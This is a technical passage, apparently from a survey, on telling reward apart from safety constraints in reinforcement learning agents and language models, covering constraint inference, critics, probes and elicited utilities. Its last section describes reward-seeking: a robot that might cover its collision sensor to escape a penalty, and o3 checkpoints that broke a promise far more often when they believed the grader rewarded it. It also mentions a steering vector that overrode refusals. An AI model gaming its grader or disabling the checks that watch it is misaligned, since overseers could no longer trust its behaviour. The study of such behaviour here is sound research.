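Suppose two agents in the small example both have an entropy bonus with τ = 1. One maximises reward under the 75% limit, and the other maximises r − 0.90c with no limit. Both take the risky action 75% of the time, so you couldn't tell them apart by watching them for longer. The table shows how often each would take the risky action if something changed and both were retrained to their new best policies.

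| Change | Agent with a limit | Agent with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| Limit removed | 88% | 75% |
| Limit tightened to 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Reward for the risky action raised to 4 | 75% | 96% |
| Reward for the risky action cut to 1 | 73% | 52% |
| Cost of the risky action doubled | 38% | 55% |

Removing the limit makes only the first agent riskier, and raising the reward makes only the second riskier, so neither is safer in general. Both have the same 75% record, so it can't show which agent to trust with a more valuable task.

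These percentages assume that the agents train again. Once training ends, a network contains neither a limit nor an update rule, and it keeps producing the same action probabilities until someone changes its weights or inputs. The two agents in the small example could have identical weights. They would then differ only in how they were trained, and no test of the finished networks could tell them apart. Removing the limit and resuming training would show what the new training objective rewards.

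(An agent that keeps adjusting its multiplier while it acts, like the one Calvo-Fullana and colleagues built, is an exception, because it carries part of the training procedure with it.)

A trained network can respond to a change only if the change appears in its input. Suppose designers train both agents on many versions of the task, varying the reward for the risky action from 1 to 3 and including that reward in the input. If the limit applies to each version separately, the first agent learns to take the risky action 73% of the time at a reward of 1 and 75% from about 1.1 upwards. The second agent's rate rises from 52% at a reward of 1 to 89% at 3. An experimenter can then compare the trained networks fairly within this range.

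At a reward of 4, though, the experimenter is also testing how well each network generalises. If the second agent takes the risky action 90% of the time instead of 96%, it might put more weight on safety than its training implied, or it might extrapolate badly from the rewards it has seen. The experimenter could separate these explanations by testing the network on unfamiliar inputs unrelated to safety and checking whether it makes errors of the same size.

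### When the observer assumes the wrong model

Ignoring a limit is one form of misspecification, in which the observer's assumption about how rewards lead to actions is false. Skalse and Abate call an assumption robust to a particular error if the inferred reward is still equivalent to the true one. By their stricter standard, two rewards are equivalent only if they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that this happens only when the rewards differ by potential-based shaping, by positive scaling, or by moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward.

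An observer who assumes the wrong temperature still recovers the correct ranking of policies. If the true temperature is 2 and the observer assumes 1, the inferred reward is half the true reward plus some potential-based shaping, and neither change affects the ranking. Ignoring a limit on safety cost can change the ranking, because the inferred reward is then off by a multiple of that cost, which is usually not potential-based.

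An observer who ignores the limit makes a larger error when the limit is stricter. In the small example, the true gap is 2 regardless of the limit. With a 75% limit, the observer infers a gap of 1.10, which is too small but has the right sign. With a 50% limit, the inferred gap is 0, so the agent seems indifferent. With a 40% limit, it is ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41, and the observer wrongly concludes that the agent prefers the safe action.

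*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews other work on false assumptions, including Freedman and colleagues' finding that the results can be catastrophic when the observer is wrong about which options the agent had. An observer who overlooks a safety limit makes a very similar mistake by assuming that the agent could choose policies that its training had ruled out. Human experts cause further problems because they often avoid risk and discount the future in ways the standard models don't allow for.

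The observer can't tell from the data which model is right. The same 75% fits a gap of 2 with a limit, with a penalty of 0.90, or with neither and a temperature of 1.82. It also fits an agent whose designers stopped its training on the way from 50% to 88%. Favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either. As Skalse and Abate recount, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a learner who infers both the reward and the model from behaviour, and favours explanations that are simple overall, will always find some that fit well but are useless.

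### Inferring the limit instead of the reward

An observer often knows what an agent is trying to achieve and wants to find out what it avoids. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and infers the constraint from the agent's behaviour. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually assume a known reward because many combinations of rewards and constraints would fit the same behaviour.

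The usual algorithm trains an agent on the known reward and compares its behaviour with the expert's. If the agent goes somewhere the expert never does, the algorithm marks that place as forbidden and trains the agent again. Training stops when the agent behaves like the expert.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an early paper, describes a method for finding the constraints that make an expert's behaviour most likely. Suppose a robot can take a short route or a long one, and the short route is worth 2 more. With τ = 1, a robot free to choose would take the long route 12% of the time. The probability that it would do so in all ten recorded runs, as the expert did, is less than one in a billion. If the short route is forbidden, that probability is 1, so the algorithm infers that the short route is forbidden.

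This approach wouldn't work in the small example, because the agent takes the risky action most of the time, so that action can't be forbidden. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) extends the approach to limits that hold only on average. Its method adjusts the cost function until an agent trained under the constraint matches the expert.

In the small example, an observer who knew the reward could work out that something lowers the risky action's appeal by 0.90, but not whether it was a limit or a fixed penalty. Researchers who infer constraints have to choose between the two, and they disagree about how much the choice matters.

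### Is a learned penalty as good as a learned constraint?

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a learned penalty is enough to infer constraints. Standard methods for constraint inference have three nested levels. The outermost searches for a cost function, the next adjusts a multiplier for it, and the innermost trains a policy. But a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 0.90 has the same effect as a cost of 0.90 with a multiplier of 1. If the algorithm can rescale the cost function, it doesn't need a separate multiplier, and the problem reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Hugessen and colleagues prove this for any set of cost functions that contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members.

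Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, agree that the simpler method, learning a penalty, needs less data. In their analysis, inferring a constraint has a higher sample complexity by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9. But they object that a learned penalty may not keep an agent safe in a new environment.

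A strict ban is the clearest case. Suppose an expert never enters a certain room, where it could earn 2, and the algorithm learns a penalty of 5 for entering. This penalty explains the expert's behaviour well, but it is too small to keep the agent out in a new task where the room is worth 10. An agent that had learned a ban would still stay out.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proves that when two experts share a limit but have different rewards, there may be no single penalty that explains both, even if the observer knows both rewards. In the small example, an expert with a reward gap of 2 needs a penalty of 0.90 to match the 75% limit, and one with a gap of 4 needs 2.90. The paper also proves that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can produce rewards whose best policies are unsafe. For example, without an entropy bonus, a 75% mix implies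 that the two actions are equally good, so taking the risky one every time is also optimal under the inferred reward.

Hugessen and colleagues recommend treating the learned function as a cost in the new task, with a new multiplier, instead of subtracting it unchanged. This works in the small example if the observer also carries over a limit on the average cost. The learned cost is 0.90 per risky action, and the expert takes the risky action 75% of the time, so its average cost is about 0.68. If the reward then rises to 4 and the designer keeps 0.68 as the limit, the new multiplier settles at about 3.2 and the agent still takes the risky action 75% of the time. If the designer subtracts the old penalty of 0.90 instead, that share rises to 96%.

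So the two papers disagree less than they seem to. A designer can take the shape of the cost function from a learned penalty, but reusing the penalty's size is unsafe. The designer also needs a limit, which has to come from another source.

Even a learned constraint may not suit a new environment. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint-learning methods tend to learn every state from which failure is unavoidable, not only the failures themselves. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second each second. An expert driver never gets closer than 40 metres to a wall at that speed, so the algorithm learns to forbid getting any closer. That constraint would be too strict for a car with brakes twice as strong, which needs only 20 metres, while a constraint learned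 from the second car would let the first one crash.

### How well constraint inference works in tests

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared four methods of inferring constraints from expert behaviour, using five simulated robots and two motorway driving tasks. The robots had to stay out of an area where they could have earned more reward. In one driving task the cars had to keep below 40 metres per second, and in the other they had to stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles. The experts were agents the researchers had trained with the true constraint.

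GACL learns a penalty and adds it to the reward. The other three learn a constraint and enforce it with a multiplier. BC2L trains a classifier to tell the expert's actions from the agent's, MECL uses maximum likelihood, and VICRL learns a range of plausible constraints. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each agent broke the true constraint.

| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
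| Half-cheetah | 0 | 47 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 58 | 73 | 39 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 84 | 88 | 59 |
| Driving, speed | 14 | 33 | 31 | 24 |
| Driving, distance | 19 | 33 | 41 | 31 |

No method was consistently best. In both driving tasks, the agent trained with the penalty method broke the constraint least often but drove badly, with average rewards of −19 and −17, compared with about −1 to 5 for the other methods.

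Hugessen and colleagues tested their own penalty method on the same five robots. Averaged across the robots, it earned more reward than MECL before breaking the constraint, and broke it less often. The results varied a lot between random seeds. The two methods also used different algorithms to train the policy, so the gain may not come from dropping the multiplier. One of the improvements was to train separate reward and cost critics and periodically reset the last layer of the cost critic, because the learned cost keeps changing while the reward doesn't. The separate critics and resets helped slightly together, but neither helped alone.

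Experts also make mistakes. When Liu, Luo and colleagues included runs in which the expert broke the constraint, the agents broke it more often too. MECL performed best, but much worse once 80% of the runs contained violations. Hugessen and colleagues, however, found that their method and MECL both kept violations close to zero for the half-cheetah robot, even at 80%.

All these tests measure how an agent behaves in the task where it learned the constraint. The two agents that behave alike in the small example would get the same score, so a good score doesn't show that a method has found the expert's actual constraint.

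### Asking people instead of watching experts

People can often say which of two runs is safer even if they can't demonstrate the task. Researchers usually turn such judgements into costs with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one run to another depends on the difference between their costs. Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF learned its cost model this way.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) points out that a model can rank every run correctly and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose the limit is 5, and eight of ten runs have a cost of 2 and two have a cost of 30. The average is 7.6, so the policy breaks the limit. The learned cost uses 0 as the limit, and training might give the eight safe runs −1 each and the two unsafe ones +3.5 each. Every run is on the correct side of 0, but the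 average is −0.1, so the policy appears to comply.

Real safety costs are often this uneven, because one collision tends to lead to more. Li and colleagues therefore add a "dead zone", which pushes the learned cost of unsafe runs above a positive number δ instead of just above 0. If this raises the two unsafe runs to +4.5, the average becomes +0.1 and the violation shows up. The table gives the average return, with the average true cost in brackets, for agents trained with the standard preference model, with the dead zone, and with the true costs.

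| Task and cost limit | True costs | Standard model | With dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.5 (20.7) | 24.3 (27.0) | 23.4 (18.5) |
| Push, 35 | 4.8 (36.2) | 4.1 (41.9) | 3.2 (34.9) |
| Button, 40 | 9.0 (38.3) | 9.0 (50.8) | 8.7 (37.5) |

Agents trained with the standard model went over the limit in all three tasks, while those trained with the dead zone stayed under it. A dead zone of size δ = 0.1 made little difference, and one of δ = 2 made the agents too cautious. The method adjusts δ during training so that the share of runs it predicts to be unsafe matches the share that people label unsafe. It assumes that those labels contain no mistakes, which is unrealistic for human judgements.

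These labels record a judgement of whether each run is safe, so they give direct evidence of where the limit is, which behaviour can't. The agent in the small example would behave the same way under a 75% limit and a penalty of 0.90, but a person who labelled runs as acceptable or not would have to decide where the limit was.

The method relies on people judging safety separately from performance. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) considers the harder case where people give a single overall preference that mixes several unknown goals. If everyone weighs reward against safety the same way, these preferences can at best reveal the mixture, as a pooled critic does. People who weigh them differently provide more information, because they disagree on the runs where reward and safety conflict.

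### What other information would help

In the small example, the simplest remedy is to observe the agent under a looser limit. If it takes risky actions 75% of the time under a 75% limit and 88% under a 90% limit, the second limit is slack and the gap must be 2. Tightening the limit doesn't help, because at 50% the agent complies exactly and the observer learns only that the gap is at least 0, which the first observation had already shown. A looser limit can also distinguish the two agents in the earlier comparison, provided that both train again, because the one trained with a fixed penalty would stay at 75% whatever the limit.

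Observing the agent in several environments helps with the ambiguity from shaping. In the example of the rerouted corridor, a potential of 10 for the left hall fits the robot's behaviour before the building work but not after it. Cao and colleagues showed that combining environments can narrow down the reward in this way. For learned constraints, *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* suggests collecting demonstrations under different dynamics and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids. In the example of the two cars, this would shrink the forbidden zone in front of the wall from 40 metres to 20. Adding cars with better brakes would shrink it further, leaving it closer to the wall itself.

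Comparing experts with different goals can also help distinguish a limit from a penalty. If one expert would take the risky action 88% of the time without a limit and another 98%, but both stop at exactly 75%, a shared limit is a much more natural explanation than two penalties that happen to give the same result. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) infers both the constraints that a group of experts shares and each expert's own preferences. Most earlier methods assume that all the experts want the same thing.

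The observer may also know where rewards can occur. In the 36-cell grid, this knowledge was enough to recover the reward almost exactly from a single expert. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a condition for when this works. The observer lists the features that the reward could depend on, and no combination of them can match a combination of shaping and safety costs. Checking this requires knowing the environment's dynamics and the safety costs. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) similarly assumes that the observer knows what form the task reward can take, though not the reward itself, and treats the rest of the overall reward as a soft constraint.

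The small example always fails this test because it has only one state and two actions, and a safety cost can explain any difference between the actions as well as a reward can. The observer has a much better chance of telling rewards from costs with the delivery robot if its rewards come only from delivering parcels at doors and its costs come only from brushing against people in the halls.

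## What can an agent's internal value estimates tell us about its trade-offs?

An agent's behaviour can't show whether a limit or a fixed penalty shaped it, so researchers also look inside the agent's networks. One place to look is the critic, but designers usually discard it after training, because an actor-critic agent needs it only to improve the policy. A trade-off that exists only in the critic therefore has no influence on the finished agent. (Agents that choose by comparing action values are an exception, because they need their value network to act.)

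### What it means to internalise a trade-off

An agent has internalised a trade-off if its policy network computes a quantity that weighs benefits against drawbacks, and that quantity drives its choices. Otherwise it may only have a habit, a learned link between a situation and an action that involves no such weighing.

A fixed habit is enough in the small example, so the agent doesn't need to weigh benefits against costs. With one state, the policy network can choose the risky action 75% of the time by always giving it log-odds of ln 3, or about 1.10. Training used the reward of 2 and the cost of 1, but the finished network doesn't need to contain either number. Weighing becomes useful when benefits and costs vary. If the delivery robot carries parcels of different values through halls with different crowds, a network that estimates and compares benefits and costs can handle combinations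 that didn't appear in training.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) sets three tests for what it calls an evaluative representation, an internal signal for how favourable something is to the model. The signal must predict the model's choices, change when the model's evaluation changes, and alter the choices when researchers alter it.

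A safety trade-off needs one more test because it involves both reward and cost. If the robot's internal exchange rate is λ = 2, raising its internal cost estimate by 1 should affect its choice as much as lowering its reward estimate by 2. If the robot avoids a crowded hall whatever the parcel is worth, it has learned to avoid crowds, but it has no exchange rate to measure.

### What a critic's number leaves out

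Suppose a pooled critic predicts −3 for some state. That value fits an expected reward of 2 and an expected cost of 5 at λ = 1, a reward of 7 and a cost of 5 at λ = 2, or a reward of −3 and no cost. Knowing λ isn't enough to recover the reward and cost, since at λ = 1 a reward of 10 and a cost of 13 also give −3.

Someone who can still run the environment could separate reward from cost by freezing the policy and retraining the critic at a different λ. For instance, the coin-flipping agent's pooled value falls from 5 to −5 when λ rises from 1 to 3, so the expected cost must be 5 and the expected reward 10. This works only if the critic has converged at each λ. Training separate critics for reward and cost gives the same answer more directly.

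Even an exact cost critic predicts only the cost expected under the current policy. Suppose the delivery robot passes an open stairwell every day, and a fall has a cost of 100. If the robot never goes near the edge, its expected cost there is 0, the same as in an empty corridor. A low prediction can therefore mean either that a place is harmless or that the policy avoids the danger.

To tell whether a low expected penalty reflects a mild hazard or a careful policy, a researcher could estimate the expected penalty of a different policy in a simulator. If a fall carries a penalty of 100 and a robot that moves at random falls on one pass in ten, its expected penalty is 10 per pass. The difference between that and the trained robot's 0 is how much the trained policy's caution reduces the expected penalty. The researcher could also use the trained robot's critic to predict the penalty for stepping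 over the edge, but the critic has no recent data on that action and may underestimate the penalty.

The table shows how much each kind of access reveals, assuming that the estimates are accurate.

| What you can inspect | What you can infer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled critic | The penalised return this policy will collect | How much of it is reward and how much is cost |
| Separate critics | The reward and cost this policy will collect | How training weighed them |
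| Separate critics and the final multiplier | The exchange rate at the end of training, once you allow for any normalisation | Whether the policy network computes that trade-off |
| Action probabilities | How strongly the policy favours each action | Whether rewards, a limit, a penalty or randomness explain the preference |
| Agent with its multiplier or budget as an input | How its choices change as you vary that input | How it would act outside the range it trained on, and which setting is right |

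If you have separate reward and cost critics and the multiplier λ, you can at least check whether the policy is consistent with them. In the small example with τ = 1, the risky action adds 2 to the reward value and 1 to the cost value compared with the safe action. At λ = 0.90, its combined advantage is 2 − 0.90 × 1 = 1.10, which matches the policy's log-odds of choosing it. A mismatch would suggest that training stopped early or that one of the critics is wrong. But a match doesn't show that the policy network computes this advantage, since a network that always gave the risky action a 75% probability would pass the same check.

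### Changing the multiplier after training

An experimenter can measure the trade-off much better with an agent that takes λ as an input, such as the one Calvo-Fullana and colleagues built, by holding the state fixed and varying only λ. In the small example, such an agent switches from the risky action to the safe one at λ = 2, so the risky action earns 2 units of reward per unit of cost.

If the agent also has an entropy bonus with τ = 1, its log-odds for the risky action are 2 − λ. At λ = 0 they equal the reward gap, which is 2. At λ = 1 they fall to 1, and the drop of 1 is the extra cost. If the agent were trained only at λ = 1, we could learn only the difference between the reward gap and the extra cost. The two are harder to separate in larger tasks, because changing λ also changes what the agent will do later. The agent also has no exchange rate of its own between reward and cost, since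 it has learned to apply whichever λ it receives.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, apply the multiplier outside the network. In-context reinforcement learning means that an agent adapts to a new task by reading the record of its recent actions, rewards and costs, while its weights stay fixed. Their network learns by imitating a teacher that searches for a hidden goal or speed limit, then makes use of what it has found. The remaining cost budget is one of the network's inputs. An extra layer predicts the immediate cost of each action, and at deployment the method adjusts the action probabilities:

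new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−λ × predicted cost)

Suppose an agent would take the risky action 75% of the time, and the predicted costs are 1 for that action and 0 for the alternative. Setting the multiplier λ to 1 reduces the 75% to about 52%. The method starts λ at 0 in each deployment and updates it with the usual rule after each episode.

The extra layer is linear, and training it doesn't alter the rest of the network, so it works as a probe, a small model that extracts information from another network's internal activity. Any cost information it extracts was already in the features the network had learned for choosing actions. But the probe doesn't show that the network uses this information, because the formula applies the penalty outside the network.

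Kwon and colleagues tried fixed values of the multiplier λ from 0.3 to 1,000 on the training tasks. They capped λ at the last value before the agent lost 25% or more of its return. The caps were 1 in a grid world, 10 for a simulated car and a two-legged runner, and 30 for a simpler navigation robot and the four-legged Ant. The caps don't rank the agents by caution, because the method measures predicted cost on a different scale in each task.

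In all five tasks, fewer episodes went over budget with the moving multiplier than at λ = 0, and the average cost fell in four. In Ant, the share of episodes over budget fell from 21.0% to 18.4%, but the average excess rose from 1.56 to 2.23. The paper proves that, for a given history, raising λ can't raise the expected predicted cost of the next action. The proof doesn't cover the cost of a whole episode, since a different action leads to different situations. Varying λ is therefore a better test of how the agent chooses its next action than of how it trades reward against cost over time.

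An experimenter could instead vary the budget input, provided the network has trained on enough combinations of budget and target return. Kwon and colleagues divided these combinations into 400 cells. In the grid world, training data with a single starting budget covered only 179 cells, while data with varied budgets covered all 400. A network trained on the single budget would have to extrapolate in the other 221, and it earned less and incurred more cost on the test tasks than one trained on varied budgets.

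### Signals inside language models

Many developers train language models without a critic, so a given model may never have had one to inspect. Researchers can still probe the model itself. A successful probe shows that information is present in the model, and altering that information can show whether the model uses it.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The probe worked almost as well when it read fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer. They then set the most important 1% of neurons to zero in one layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3% on average across four layers. When they removed random neurons instead, accuracy was 74.6%. In one of those layers, removing the important neurons barely affected the model's recall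 of facts.

The neurons therefore seem to contain something like a critic's forecast. But a forecast of success isn't a preference, and the experiment had no safety penalty to weigh against success. Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence preliminary, partly because the neurons they removed may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations. Removing those could disrupt a model's reasoning even if they play no part in forecasting success.

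Gilg and colleagues come closer to measuring a preference. They asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used its choices to score each task. A linear probe on the model's activations then predicted the scores of unseen tasks with a correlation of about 0.87. This probe did better than one trained on a separate model's encoding of the text, so the task's content alone doesn't explain the result.

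The direction the probe found also controlled which task the model chose. When the researchers added it to the model's activity on one task and subtracted it on the other, the probability of choosing the first task rose to about 99%. Reversing the signs cut it to about 1%, and a random direction of the same size had no effect. Adding the probe's direction also overrode the model's refusals of harmful requests.

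This vector passes all three tests, but it gives each task only one number. A harmful task that scores well for other reasons could get the same number as a harmless but dull one, just as the same pooled value can come from different mixes of rewards and penalties. The scores also depend on the role the model is playing, so an exchange rate measured in one role may not hold in another. By default, harmless tasks scored 4.52 higher than harmful ones, but when the model was prompted to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher.

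A direction in a model's activity that separates cases well may also be a poor way to steer the model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied conflicting instructions, such as whether to use a numbered or a bulleted list. The direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 on the paper's steering measure, while the best result was 0.530. The researchers also had to check the output text, because in one setting 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops. Similarly, a change in an agent's rate of unsafe actions could be misleading if altering the network has damaged the agent's ability to act.

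None of these studies compared models trained with and without a safety penalty. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) may come closest. It trains probes in each layer to separate preferred answers from rejected ones, but this contrast doesn't isolate a safety penalty.

For a direct comparison, researchers could train copies of the same model under three conditions: no penalty, a fixed penalty, and a penalty whose multiplier changes during training. They would then probe each copy for expected reward and expected cost, alter each signal, and measure how the model's choices changed. They would need to show that the penalty changed how much the cost information affects those choices. Finding that information wouldn't be enough, because a language model may already encode what is harmful before this training begins.

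### Utilities from forced choices

Another approach is to ask a language model many questions and work out a trade-off from its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They fitted an average utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that

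probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Probes also predicted the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models.

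The closest counterpart to λ is the exchange rate between two goods. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of *N* units of a good as *a* ln *N* + *b*. In this fit, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. If *a* = 1 for both countries, *b* would be about 2.3 higher for Japan, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The researchers note that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

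Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that one set of utilities is not enough to describe a model's preferences. They had seven models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Suppose a model prefers A to B 80% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. If its choices came from a single ranking with the same kind of noise on every item, it would prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than such noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the options were held fixed.

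Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows a different variance for each outcome, so it can break the 80% rule too. But it can't produce a cycle in which each preference holds more than half the time, and Chawla and colleagues found such cycles. When one of two people had to die in an accident, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

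They propose instead that a model switches between several consistent rankings, and this often predicted new choices better. If so, an average exchange rate could be badly misleading. Suppose the agent in the small example acts as if λ = 0 half the time and λ = 4 the other half, with τ = 1. It takes the risky action 88% of the time when λ = 0 and 12% of the time when λ = 4. The average is 50%, the same rate as an agent with a constant λ of 2, even though this agent never uses that value.

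One ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on everything except jokes, so the switching isn't universal. Some models also needed several rankings for city populations, which have right answers, so the extra rankings may partly reflect confusion about facts. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found few cycles when models chose between financial risks, but their choices depended on an option's position and on which other options were available, neither of which should matter.

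Even a stable preference may have little effect on what a model does on other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94% of held-out choices in seven models. They then asked each model to produce essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. Other models judged the work without seeing what was at stake.

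| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Explicit request for strong effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, or no cause | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome made no reliable difference to quality for any combination of model and task. A request for effort helped in 25 of 28, so the models could clearly do better work, and the results for harmful causes show that a stated consequence can affect quality. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions. The two findings are compatible because naming a favourite is still a choice between outcomes, and a model can make that choice without being motivated to write a better essay to obtain the outcome.

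### Does training make reward the goal?

How to interpret any of these signals depends partly on what reward does during training. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against the common assumption that a capable agent will come to pursue its reward signal. It argues that in algorithms that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to pick it up. The robot has no reason to care about the button that delivers reward unless thoughts about reward were already guiding its actions.

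For a safety penalty, this means λ helps shape what the agent learns but needn't appear anywhere in the finished network. Suppose a sensor records each time the delivery robot brushes against a person. A robot that has learned to avoid people would leave the sensor alone, while one that pursues penalised reward might cover it to avoid the penalty. The two robots behave the same way as long as neither can reach the sensor.

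The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Turner that a system that understands its situation will tend to score higher by choosing actions for their expected reward than by simply trying to do the task. Training should therefore favour reward-seeking over time. Lukas Finnveden added that this is more likely if reward always differs slightly from any other goal. For example, if the robot's sensor misses light contact, a policy aimed at the sensor's reading will keep scoring slightly higher than one aimed at avoiding people.

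Steve Byrnes and Richard Ngo defended part of Turner's case, arguing that an agent never explores everything, so it may settle on another goal before it finds the situations where that goal conflicts with getting reward. Christiano answered that this is plausible only if reward matches the task perfectly in practice. Whether an agent pursues reward also depends on its algorithm. An agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward pursues reward by design. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

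Turner wrote that he hadn't yet analysed agents that start out as language models. Such a model may already contain knowledge of rewards and graders, the processes that score its answers, so training could strengthen reasoning about them from the start. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its training. They trained two versions of each copy on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other, the two are reversed. They then gave both versions a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise.

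| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late copy's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. In a related test of coding style, OpenAI used a fictional EU law as a control to check that the models weren't just copying whichever style the documents mentioned. Training another model to cheat on tests also raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

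These results are good evidence against the view that training rarely produces reward-seeking. They don't show that the model values reward for its own sake, because it might please the grader to protect some other goal, and the method can't distinguish between these two motives. All the o3 copies came from a run without safety training, so the study can't show what a safety penalty would have changed.

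The same method could test a safety penalty directly. Researchers could train a model with the penalty, then convince one version that graders no longer penalise unsafe actions and another that they still do. If only the first version became less safe, its caution would depend on expecting the penalty. If both stayed equally safe, their caution would no longer depend on that belief, but it could be either a habit or a real weighing of harm against benefit.
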